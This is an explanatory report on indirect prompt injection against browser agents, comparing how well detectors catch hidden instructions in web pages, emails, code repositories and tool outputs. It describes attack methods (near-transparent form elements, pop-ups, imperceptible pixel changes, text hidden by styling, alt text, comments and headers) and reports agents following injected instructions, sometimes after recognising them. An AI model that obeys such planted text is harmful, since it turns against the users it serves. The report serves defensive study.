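# Why hidden instructions to AI agents are harder to detect in web pages than in documents

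## What does an agent receive when it opens a web page?

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing or calling tools. Most web agents are large language models connected to a browser. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a new class of browsers with a built-in agent, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both released in 2025. A user might ask the agent to book a nonstop flight for Saturday, and it then reads whatever pages the task requires. Strangers wrote those pages, and some of them include text meant for agents.

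An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in content an AI system reads, meant to divert it from what its user asked. It is called indirect because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and other applications. One defense is a detector, a model or rule that labels content as containing an injection or not. One might expect detectors to have more trouble with web pages than with emails, code repositories or the output of software tools. Whether they do depends partly on what they scan, and a web page can give them several things to scan.

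### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. Gupta and Tembey similarly argue in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) that the web pages, emails and tool outputs an agent reads deserve different levels of trust, yet all enter the model in one token sequence and pass through the same layers.

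Developers wrap each part of the text an agent receives in role tags that mark it as the user's request, the output of a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of text follows these tags. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical text in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped an entire short conversation about gardening in the user's tag. Style outweighed the tag: for passages written like the model's reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to user text. This case study used one small open model, but the paper reports the same pattern in others.

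*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation of instructions from data into a model's architecture, measures how well a model separates them. Its test uses 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to either part of the pair, and a model scores well if it obeys the addition in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

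A model that confuses data with instructions will do so in an email as well as on a web page, so any extra difficulty in detecting hidden instructions in web pages must come from how their content reaches the model.

### From the server to the model

MDN's *Populating the page*, a reference article for web developers, describes how a browser loads a page. The browser requests an address, and the server replies with headers (technical lines that the page does not display) and a file of HTML, the markup language of the web. From this file the browser builds the document object model, or DOM, a tree of all the page's elements, including those it never displays. It processes the style rules separately, then combines them with the DOM into a render tree, which leaves out the page's head section and every element whose style is "display: none". It then calculates the size and position of each element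 in the render tree and paints the result as pixels. Alongside the DOM, the browser maintains an accessibility tree, a simplified list of the page's elements and their labels, made for screen readers. Scripts can change the DOM after the page is painted, and the browser then repeats the later steps.

The form in which a page reaches a model is its page view. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the views that web agents use: the raw HTML, the accessibility tree, a screenshot, a screenshot with a numbered box around each element the agent can click, a text list of those numbered elements, and the page's images with machine-written captions. Other systems extract the text, either plain or as Markdown, a simple format that keeps headings and links. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on the raw response, which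 includes the server's headers. The same page can look very different from one view to another. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints an early Wikipedia home page in three views: nested tags, a short outline of headings and links, and a picture.

Developers have good reasons to choose different formats, most obviously length. In *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), agents working on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, averaged 6,720 input tokens per step with the accessibility tree and 56,653 with HTML. Vardanyan, whose company sells a browser agent, describes a form field for a weight in kilograms that took up more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. The shorter format doesn't always produce better results, though. On WorkArena, GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, completed 73.3% of tasks with HTML and 55.8% with the tree, while the small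 open model gpt-oss-20b completed 27.6% with HTML and 46.4% with the tree. Accessibility trees also vary in detail. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) used a "rich" tree and a "simple" one that omits information such as whether a button opens a menu.

### The agent as a function

Liu and colleagues write one step of an agent's work as

$a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, H_t)$

Here $f$ is the model and $t$ is the step number. The observation $o_t$ is the current page in whatever view the agent uses. The user prompt $p_u$ is the user's request, the system prompt $p_s$ holds the developer's standing instructions, and $H_t$ is the list of actions the agent has already taken, which some agents don't use. The output $a_t$ is the next action, such as clicking element 12. The browser carries it out, the site changes, and the agent receives a new observation, $o_{t+1}$.

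In the *ANGLER* (2026) experiments, for example, the agent received at every step its task, the page's address, its previous action, the accessibility tree with a number for each element, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. Some agents also keep earlier observations. Enomoto and colleagues gave theirs up to nine past pages. In such a design, an injection stays in the model's input after the agent leaves the page that contained it.

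An attacker who can edit a page controls part of $o_t$ and nothing else in the formula. The attack succeeds if the contaminated observation leads the model to produce the action the attacker wanted. Attacks differ in which views they contaminate. Liu and colleagues catalogued six published attacks. All six can alter the screenshot, four can alter the accessibility tree, four the raw HTML, and three the text list of numbered elements. A detector therefore protects an agent only to the extent that it scans what that agent receives.

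### One shop page in several views

A hypothetical web page sells a kettle and shows its price, £24. Below the edge of the window, a customer has written that the kettle boils fast but the lid is stiff. A button shows only a picture of a basket, but its code includes a label for screen readers, "Add kettle to basket". The entries in a collapsed menu headed "Delivery and returns" are already in the page's code, but the browser will not display them until someone clicks the heading.

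| View | Price | Review | Button's label | Menu entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Extracted text, all elements | kept | kept | dropped | kept |
| Extracted text, displayed elements only | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Accessibility tree | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| Screenshot of the window | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Numbered screenshot with its text list | kept | dropped | kept, in the list | dropped |

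The two kinds of extracted text correspond to two standard browser functions. According to MDN's *Node* reference, textContent returns the content of every element, including scripts and style rules, while innerText takes styling into account and leaves out hidden elements. Neither returns the button's label, because the label is an attribute inside a tag rather than text between tags. A Markdown converter may keep or omit hidden text. Markdown preserves more structure than plain text, which can matter to a detector. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), a system for spotting phishing sites, performed slightly worse on stripped text than on Markdown or HTML.

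The menu entries are missing from the accessibility tree because an element that the page's style or code explicitly hides is hidden from screen readers too, as Boxhall, Gash and Kearney explain in *Hiding and updating content*. However, an undisplayed element can still supply the label of a displayed one, as W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* illustrates. In the sample that *SCUBA* (2025) prints of the text list that comes with a numbered screenshot, most lines give an element's number, type and label, so words that appear nowhere in the picture can still reach the model.

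The kettle page is harmless, and its hidden parts are there for good reasons, but an injection in any of the same places would also appear in some views of the page and not others. A detector that scans displayed text would miss an injection in the button's label, although an agent working from the accessibility tree would receive it. A detector that scans the raw HTML could flag text in the menu that this agent has not received. If the agent then clicks the heading, the browser displays the menu entries and they enter the tree, so a scan of the tree just before the click would have missed them.

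Extracting plain text from a page can also remove evidence that a passage was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues point out that HTML includes this evidence, such as the passage's styling or its position inside a comment. In plain text, the same passage looks like ordinary content. On the kettle page, the menu entries would follow the review as if they were part of it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *BrowseSafe++* that converting a web page can remove or alter an injection. Their benchmark contains 38,675 attacked pages, most of them built around injections found on live websites. They supply every page in four views, checked that each injection appears in all four, and discarded pages that still failed after three attempts to place it. This makes detectors' scores comparable across views, but it also excludes cases in which conversion deletes the injection.

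### Emails, repositories and tool returns

A person reading a plain-text email sees the same characters that the model receives, and a detector can scan those characters too. The same is usually true of source files in a code repository and of tool results, such as the few lines a weather service sends back.

Web pages differ from an agent's other inputs in degree. Many emails are written in HTML and can contain text that the mail program does not display. A PDF can also contain text that a reader cannot see, and David C's main example of an indirect injection is a job applicant's CV with hidden text addressed to the recruiter's AI. Repositories often include Markdown files whose comments disappear when a website formats them for reading. A tool that fetches web pages may return one as its output. Web pages are distinctive because several views of them are in everyday use and because they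 can change while the agent works.

### How researchers score detectors and agents

Suppose a test contains 100 attacked pages and 100 harmless ones, and a detector flags 80 of the attacked pages and 10 of the harmless ones. Recall, which some papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of attacked items that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, here 80 of 90, or 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, here 2 × 0.80 × 0.89 / (0.80 + 0.89), or 0.84.

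F1 depends on the mixture of pages as well as on the detector. If the same detector scans 100 attacked pages among 9,900 harmless ones, it still flags 80 attacks, but it now flags 990 harmless pages. Precision drops to 7.5% and F1 to 0.14, although recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged. Attacks are far more common in many benchmarks than in ordinary browsing. In BrowseSafe++, where every attacked page has a clean twin, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an F1 of 91.55 out of 100 on HTML while flagging 14.32% of the clean pages.

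The false alarm rate also depends on whether errors are counted per segment or per page. Liu and colleagues scored detectors on segments of pages, such as single comments, and a combination of several detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of the harmless comments and issue reports. Their 806 segments came from 120 pages, about 6.7 per page. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717, or 15.5%.

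Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an agent follows the injected instruction. It measures the agent's resistance, but a low rate can have causes other than caution. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained real injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given plain text, 1.1% when given HTML and 0.2% when given raw responses. But in 25.8% of the raw-response runs, the model produced no usable output because the input was too long.

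A model that recognises an injection also may not resist it. In six of those runs the model identified the injection and complied anyway, and Chen and colleagues found models that flagged injections when asked to look for them but followed the same ones during a task. Gupta and Tembey separated the two abilities more systematically by testing detectors that read a model's internal state. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random attacked input above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. PIShield, which learns to tell injected inputs from clean ones, scored 0.898 on attacks that the open model Qwen3.6 had resisted and 0.637 on attacks that had worked. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has shifted away from the user's instruction, scored higher on the successful attacks (0.949) than on the failed ones (0.691).

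## Is detection worse on web pages than in emails, repositories and tool returns?

The simplest test of the premise is to run the same detectors on injections from several kinds of source and compare recall. Liu and colleagues did roughly this in WAInjectBench, released in October 2025 and presented at a workshop in November 2026. Their data include emails, forum comments and issue reports from a code-hosting site, as well as text from web interfaces. They ran 12 detectors, six on text and six on images.

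### Six attacks and twelve detectors

The malicious samples come from six published attacks. VWA-Adv alters a product photo so that a captioning model writes a misleading caption. EIA adds nearly transparent form elements to a page, and Pop-up adds pop-up windows. WASP uses forum posts and issue reports, while VPI uses pop-ups, emails or chat messages, depending on the site. WebInject changes a page's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The attacks' highest success rates against agents ranged from 67% for VWA-Adv to 100% for VPI.

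The text set has 991 malicious segments. Two annotators agreed that 601 of them contain an explicit instruction to the agent. The other 390 are meant to steer the agent without one. The malicious segments and the 2,707 harmless ones fall into the same four categories: comments and issue reports, emails and messages, image captions, and interface text.

Five of the text detectors work on their own. Known-answer detection gives a language model a secret string to repeat and tells it to ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. DataSentinel builds on this idea with a model fine-tuned against a simulated attacker. PromptArmor uses GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to judge whether the text contains a malicious instruction. PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta. The fifth converts each text into a vector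 of numbers and applies a simple classifier to the vector. Liu and colleagues also tested a combined detector, which flags a segment if any of the five does. None of the trained detectors was trained on attacks against web agents.

### Recall on each kind of text

PromptArmor had the highest average recall of the five, and DataSentinel came next. The table gives their recall and that of the combined detector.

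| Text scanned | Attack | Malicious segments | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and messages | VPI | 31 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Comments and issue reports | WASP | 84 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Web text, explicit instruction | EIA | 62 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Web text, explicit instruction | VPI | 114 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Pop-up text, explicit instruction | Pop-up | 216 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
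| Web text, no explicit instruction | EIA | 186 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image captions, explicit instruction | VWA-Adv | 94 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Image captions, no explicit instruction | VWA-Adv | 204 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

Openly worded web text was easier to detect than email, contrary to the premise that detection is harder on web pages. PromptArmor caught 17 of the 31 malicious emails and messages, but 166 of the 176 openly worded segments that EIA and VPI placed in web interfaces. VPI supplied samples of both kinds, so the gap does not come only from comparing different attacks. The small number of emails does not explain the gap either. On VPI's samples, the 95% confidence interval for PromptArmor's recall is about 38% to 71% for emails and messages and about 90% to 98% for web text. However, the emails and the web text were different samples, and a difference in wording or length could account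 for the gap.

False alarm rates don't support the premise either, at least when measured per segment. DataSentinel wrongly flagged 3.5% of the harmless emails and messages, 2.0% of the comments and issue reports, and 0.5% of the web text. PromptArmor's rate was at most 0.25% in every category.

Injections in other web content were much harder to detect than those in email. PromptArmor caught 2 of the 216 pop-up texts, although the annotators had found an explicit instruction in every one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the additional text in the pop-ups, which obscures the instruction. No text detector caught any of the 186 EIA segments that lacked an explicit instruction.

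An average over all web text would hide this split. PromptArmor caught 168 of the 578 malicious web-text segments, or 29%, compared with 55% on emails and messages. The 29% depends on how many samples of each attack the benchmark includes, so these two figures alone don't show that web pages are harder. With fewer pop-ups and more VPI text, the web-text rate would be the higher of the two.

Two further experiments suggest that the detectors were responding to how an attack is written. In one, the researchers rewrote the WASP comments by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping their intent. The text was still a comment and only the wording had changed, but PromptArmor's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.36. (Its recall on the original comments was 0.61 in the main experiment, so the measurement is somewhat unstable.)

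In the other experiment, they retrained the vector-based detector on half of the samples from one attack at a time. After training on WASP, it caught 90% of the remaining WASP comments, up from none, but still missed every sample from the other attacks. If web text had a common property that made injections in it easy or hard to recognise, more of this training would probably have carried over.

### The same attacks as pictures

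The image set contains 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, mostly screenshots of whole pages. The best single detector was again GPT-4o, which the researchers asked directly whether an image was malicious. They also tested LLaVA, a smaller open model, with and without fine-tuning; a classifier that works on a numerical summary of the image; and JailGuard, which alters an image in several ways and checks whether a model's descriptions of the versions disagree. A final detector combined all five.

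GPT-4o flagged 75% of the pop-up attacks in screenshots, while PromptArmor, which also runs on GPT-4o, caught about 1% of them as text. GPT-4o also did better with screenshots for WASP, flagging 93% of the comments in screenshots and 61% as text. For EIA's explicit instructions, it did better with text, flagging 92% compared with 78% in screenshots. It wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the harmless screenshots.

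The comparison is imperfect because a screenshot shows the whole page, while a text segment is only a piece of it. Liu and colleagues think the image detectors benefit from visible changes to the layout, such as an added pop-up or form. A detector could flag an odd-looking window without reading the instruction inside it.

GPT-4o failed to detect changes that nobody can see. It flagged none of the 500 WebInject screenshots and none of the 283 screenshots of pages with VWA-Adv's altered photos. It flagged 3% of the photos when given them alone. The combined image detector caught 13% of the WebInject screenshots, but it also flagged 17% of the harmless ones.

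Altered pictures matter more on web pages because many web agents work from screenshots. Emails and source files can include images too, but an agent that reads email through a text interface may never receive them.

These figures come from GPT-4o, which is several generations older than GPT-6 Astra, the model Chen and colleagues tested on web pages in 2026. A current model would probably catch more of the openly worded instructions in emails and comments. It might also close the gap between email and web text, since PromptArmor had little room left to improve on web text. The harmless emails and text messages come from public datasets for spam filtering, so they may not resemble what an agent reads in a real inbox.

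### Detectors in repositories and terminals

Coding agents are a useful comparison because they read files and command output without a browser. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 40 tasks for command-line agents, with 56 attacks placed in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives.

In the detector tests, a safety classifier checked the content an agent was about to read for attempts to override the agent's instructions. A fixed placeholder replaced any content the classifier flagged. On a deliberately difficult subset, attacks succeeded in 58.2% of runs without a defense, 43.8% with Qwen Guard and 44.0% with Llama Guard. The rate fell to 14.3% when the agent was instead told, at the start and after every observation, to ignore instructions in what it read.

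The classifiers thus stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, assuming the runs are comparable. They are only roughly comparable, because some models did not complete every defense on the same tasks. Both classifiers were designed mainly to screen conversations for harmful content, which partly explains the result. Still, detection was poor even though the content came from files and terminals rather than web pages.

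A different detector did much better in a similar setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, includes tests with and without "prompt injection probes", which check the results of an agent's tool calls before the model acts on them and flag apparent injected instructions. In coding tasks, the probes reduced attack success from 9.26% to 2.05%, a cut of 78%. The attacks and models differ from those in INFUSE, so the detectors may not account for the whole difference. But results vary so much within this one kind of environment that a detection rate from repositories is a poor baseline for judging web pages unless the same detector has also scanned the pages.

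Researchers have built suitable test material for email and for the output of other software tools. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) presents a dataset from an email-based prompt injection challenge. AgentDojo, an older benchmark, gives agents separate tools for email, banking, calendars and shopping, and tests them with injections. Comparing detection on these with detection on web pages would require running the same detector on them and on a web benchmark at the same false-positive rate.

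### Which surfaces do agents resist best?

Published comparisons more often measure how well agents resist attacks than what share of attacks detectors catch. In INFUSE, about four in five attacks failed across 19 models, yet no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs. In most of the failed attacks, therefore, the agent gave no open sign that it had recognised the attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no hint of this in its final answer. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that used software tools, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through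 screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% against coding agents. The computer-use scenarios, which had the middle success rate, were the closest to web browsing in the competition because they took place in small web applications, with injections in sidebars, advertisements and similar places.

The differences between settings are statistically clear but hard to interpret. Three of the 13 models could not process images and were not tested in the computer-use scenarios, so the settings' averages do not all cover the same models. Some models also departed from the overall order. Attacks succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use against both Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%).

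Participants also adapted their attacks to each scenario. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the attackers' strategies by success in each of three settings, and only one strategy made the top three in all of them. The settings therefore differ in the injections themselves as well as in where they appear. Attack success also varies with the task. In INFUSE, where every agent worked at a command line, average attack success ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task. A benchmark's choice of tasks could easily make one surface look weaker than another.

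These rankings are unstable. Tool use was the weakest setting in the competition but is the strongest in Anthropic's system card, which reports results on a different benchmark. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, built that benchmark from 1,804 attacks submitted to such contests. Given 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

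Anthropic also ran separate tests of each surface, with these results for Fable 5.1:

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without probes | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated, trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger version of the same attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | Automated, optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
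| Browser use | Professional red teamers, using attacks developed on an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% | 0%, with an action filter added |

Coding has by far the worst results in this table and browsing has much better ones, but the settings were tested with different attackers and, to a large extent, different models. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer in its place. In the first coding test, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In computer use, only 10% of requests went to the older model, so the coding and computer-use rows mostly describe different models.

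Seven months earlier, computer use was more vulnerable than coding. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successful attacks in a coding environment. In computer use with extended reasoning, the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. For Fable 5.1, 200 attempts per scenario produced at least one success in 38 of 40 coding scenarios with the stronger attacker, and in 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios. If the order can reverse between two releases from the same company, it depends more on the current models and attackers than on differences between source files and screens.

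Other published comparisons are between models rather than types of input. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but an overall improvement doesn't show whether injections remain harder to detect in web pages than in other inputs.

Anthropic's results most relevant to detection show that the probes helped more in coding than in computer use. With Claude Fable 5, the previous model, they cut attack success by 75% in the first coding test but by only 23% in computer use, from 2.50% to 1.93%. With Claude Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, they cut it by 85% in coding and not at all in computer use, though the computer-use figure is based on five successful attacks. This would fit the idea that injections are harder to detect on a screen than in files.

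Claude Sonnet 5 fits this pattern less well. The probes prevented only 19% of successful attacks against it in the stronger coding test, but 35% in computer use. With reasoning turned off, the figures were 7% and 79%. A reduction in attack success is also an imperfect measure of recall, because it leaves out attacks that the probes flagged but the model would have resisted anyway. The browser test can't be used for this comparison, because Anthropic turned on the probes together with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The fall in attack success from 2.64% to zero may be due as much to the filter as to detection.

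### Holding the injection fixed

None of these studies puts the same injection in an email, a repository file, a tool result and a web page and measures one detector's recall on each. Without such a test, researchers cannot separate the effect of the web page from the effects of the attack's wording, the attacker's effort and the choice of task. The gap exists partly because researchers have mostly built each benchmark around a single type of agent. Nguyen and colleagues compare five earlier benchmarks and find that each covers one setting, such as tool use or browsing.

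INFUSE includes a similar controlled experiment, but it varies the agent program instead of the surface. It replayed attacks that had succeeded in the simple agent program used for most of the study in two commercial coding programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 of 456 attacks, or 22%, succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second run in the original program too, since Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks did not work reliably even when repeated on the same model. Even so, the surrounding software can affect the outcome a great deal, and it usually changes along with the surface when researchers compare a coding agent with a browser agent.

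A controlled test would also need stricter definitions of "email" and "repository", because webmail and issue reports on code-hosting sites are also web pages. In WAInjectBench, the malicious emails and issue reports belong to attacks on agents that read them in a browser, but the text detectors received them without the surrounding page. The scores in those rows therefore measure how recognisable the text is, regardless of how it reaches the agent.

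Detection can depend heavily on how the agent retrieves the content. An agent might fetch an email through an email API and receive only the sender, subject and body. If it opens the same email in a browser, it may receive the body along with menus, advertisements, screen-reader labels and a screenshot. The injection could be identical in both cases, but the detector has more harmless text to sort through in the browser.

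## How much hidden text reaches agents, and in which views?

An injection reaches a model only if it is on the page and survives conversion to the agent's page view. In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues published a large count of injections on the public web, along with the page-view experiment mentioned earlier. They found most injections in places that visitors don't see. A typical agent doesn't see many of those places either, so the share of injections hidden from people is a poor guide to how many hidden injections reach agents.

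### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues relied mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They gathered typical injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then added variants with different verbs and targets, for a total of 3,963 phrases. Running a trained detector over so many pages would have been impractical, so they searched for the phrases directly. They also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected servers, including those that no web page links to.

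The search returned 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers labelled similar matches in groups and inspected the unresolved ones individually. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl, 43% of the matches were injections.

Injections of this kind are rare. In the Common Crawl sample, they appeared on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000 addresses, and those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the combined set. One template appears 1,463 times on two hosts, which is nearly a tenth of all the injections in the study. Percentages of the total therefore partly reflect the habits of a few site owners.

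Site owners wrote most of these injections themselves. About 78% were in the site's own content, 20% were in material supplied by others, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in comments and other user contributions. Some injections had more than one purpose. The most common, with 8,894 cases, was to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce junk. In 4,093 cases the text asserted copyright or tried to protect personal information, and in 3,096 it tried to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 injections tried to extract confidential data. Most of the text was aimed at scrapers, programs that collect web content in bulk, so the study is better evidence of where site owners put messages for machines than of where someone trying to steal data would put them.

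The search method also limits the study's findings because it looks for explicit commands in familiar wording, nearly all of it English. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task, but a search list made up largely of override phrases would find little else. The search would probably have missed most of the 390 segments in WAInjectBench that steer an agent without a command. It could not find instructions inside images, text that a script assembles after the page loads, or text that a site serves only to AI agents. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound.

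### Where the injections were

Most of the injections (10,779, or 70%) were in parts of a page that browsers never display: HTTP headers, comments in the code, page metadata, and structured data, which describes a page's content to search engines in a machine-readable format. The other 4,608 were in page elements such as paragraphs. In January 2026, about three months after the crawl, the researchers opened these pages in an automated browser and checked whether a person could see the text. They judged 2,703 injections not visible and 236 visible. Another 1,583 were no longer there, and 86 were on pages that would not load.

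Of the injections the researchers could still check, 92% were not visible. The missing ones leave some doubt about that figure. Some were probably in job advertisements and other listings that had since expired, but others may be missing because the site showed the automated browser a different page. To make this less likely, the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand.

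The study sorts the hiding techniques into four categories: suppressing the text's display, obscuring it visually, placing it out of view, and covering it with other elements. Some of its ten detection tests can count text that a visitor could still read. Text counted as not visible if its contrast with the background fell below a ratio of 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, though many people can read text somewhat below that threshold. Text outside the visible part of the window also counted, although a visitor may be able to scroll to it. These were two of the three most common findings, with 2,397 and 1,802 cases. However, the ten tests produced 8,726 positive results for 2,703 injections, more than three each on average, which suggests that many of the texts were hidden in several ways at once.

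Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could itself serve as a signal for detectors, although ordinary pages contain plenty of legitimate hidden text too.

A bigger problem with the 70% figure is that most of it comes from HTTP headers, which held 7,887 injections, 51% of the total. Headers do not become part of the DOM, so an agent that works from HTML, extracted text, an accessibility tree or a screenshot normally doesn't receive them. The reviewers also counted every header match as genuine, reasoning that there is no reason for ordinary headers to contain such phrases. That is plausible, since more than 99% of these injections were in header fields whose names refer to AI or language models.

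Without the headers, the total is 7,500 injections. Of these, 39% were in comments, metadata and structured data, and another 36% were in page elements but not visible. Most injections are still hidden, but nearly half of the hidden ones are now in ordinary page elements, where an agent is much more likely to receive them.

### What survives extraction

Whether an agent receives the rest depends on how its software extracts text. Writesonic, a marketing company that tracks what AI assistants say about brands, tested this in March 2026. It built a page with 62 invented words, each in a different place, and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Copilot which words they found. The table shows the results beside the counts from the web search.

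| Place | Injections found on the web | Share of total | Assistants that reported a test word there |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | Not tested |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | 0 of 6 |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% | 0 of 6 |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | 0 of 6 for most fields, 5 of 6 for the page title |
| Text in page elements | 4,608 | 30% | 5 or 6 of 6, even when styling hid it |

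The last row is simplified, because a few of the 4,608 injections were in attributes inside tags. Three assistants reported a word in an image's alt text attribute (a description for people who cannot see the image), but none reported a word in a data attribute, which holds information for scripts.

Writesonic attributes these results to the assistants' software, which converts HTML into Markdown before the model receives it and removes nearly all of the page's head section, along with scripts and comments. Three of the assistants fetch the HTML without running the page's scripts or applying its style rules, so they treat a passage that a browser would hide as ordinary text. If other agents work the same way, the injections most likely to reach them are those in page elements, including the 2,703 that people could not see. Most of the other hidden injections would not reach them.

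Agents differ in how much hidden text they receive. One that works from raw HTML receives comments and structured data, while some tools remove hidden text. Arcjet, a company that sells security software to developers, put one visible and one hidden marker on a test page. GitHub Copilot's page-fetching tool consistently reported the visible marker and never the hidden one. The Copilot in Writesonic's test, a different product, did report text hidden by styling.

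Asking an assistant what it found is also an imperfect way to learn what text it received. *When Bots Browse*, a study of advertising aimed at AI agents, tested ten agents on 15 ways of embedding content in a page. Content in 12 of these formats never appeared in any agent's answer. But five of the ten agents also failed to mention a recommendation in visible text, so an omission from the answer doesn't prove that the text was missing from the model's input.

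A small experiment in Saxton's *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026) shows more directly how extraction changes a page. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions for AI assistants. One was in an HTML comment, one was in an image's alt text, three were hidden by styling, and one was a visible note. The extractor kept the text between tags and ignored the style rules, so it dropped the comment and the alt text but passed on the other four instructions in the same form as the prices and collection days. The model received the £52 annual price that visitors saw, along with an instruction to call the service free.

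Three of the five injections that a visitor could not see reached the model. The extractor removed the other two, but it also removed the evidence that these three were hidden. A detector scanning the extractor's output could have judged them only by their wording and by how well they fit the rest of the page.

Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a setup used for scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could write files, run commands and send email. Each time, the system answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not follow them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none. The test can't give a general detection rate, because it used one page on one person's home system and all the instructions were openly worded. *Search Engine World's Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports a test with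 a single hidden line, which one assistant obeyed and three warned the user about. The others may have ignored the line or never received it.

### The same injections in four views

Khodayari and colleagues measured the effect of the page view using 100 distinct injections chosen at random, each with the page it came from. Each of the 13 models summarised every page in four views: plain text, HTML, a raw response, and a snapshot (a structured outline that browser-automation software makes from the rendered page). The researchers inspected every answer from the 5,200 runs by hand. The last column of the table gives compliance excluding runs that ended in errors.

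| View | Followed the injection | Ended in an error | Followed it, excluding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

According to the researchers, plain text lacks the signs of hiding that HTML preserves, so the model is more likely to mistake the instruction for legitimate content.

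The errors, mostly from overlong inputs, complicate the comparison but alone are unlikely to explain the gap. For HTML to match plain text, models would have had to follow the injections in about 14% of the failed HTML runs. Even the small models, which were the most compliant and had the most trouble with long inputs, followed only 8.0% of the injections in plain text. The snapshots caused few errors, and models still followed injections in them much less often than in plain text.

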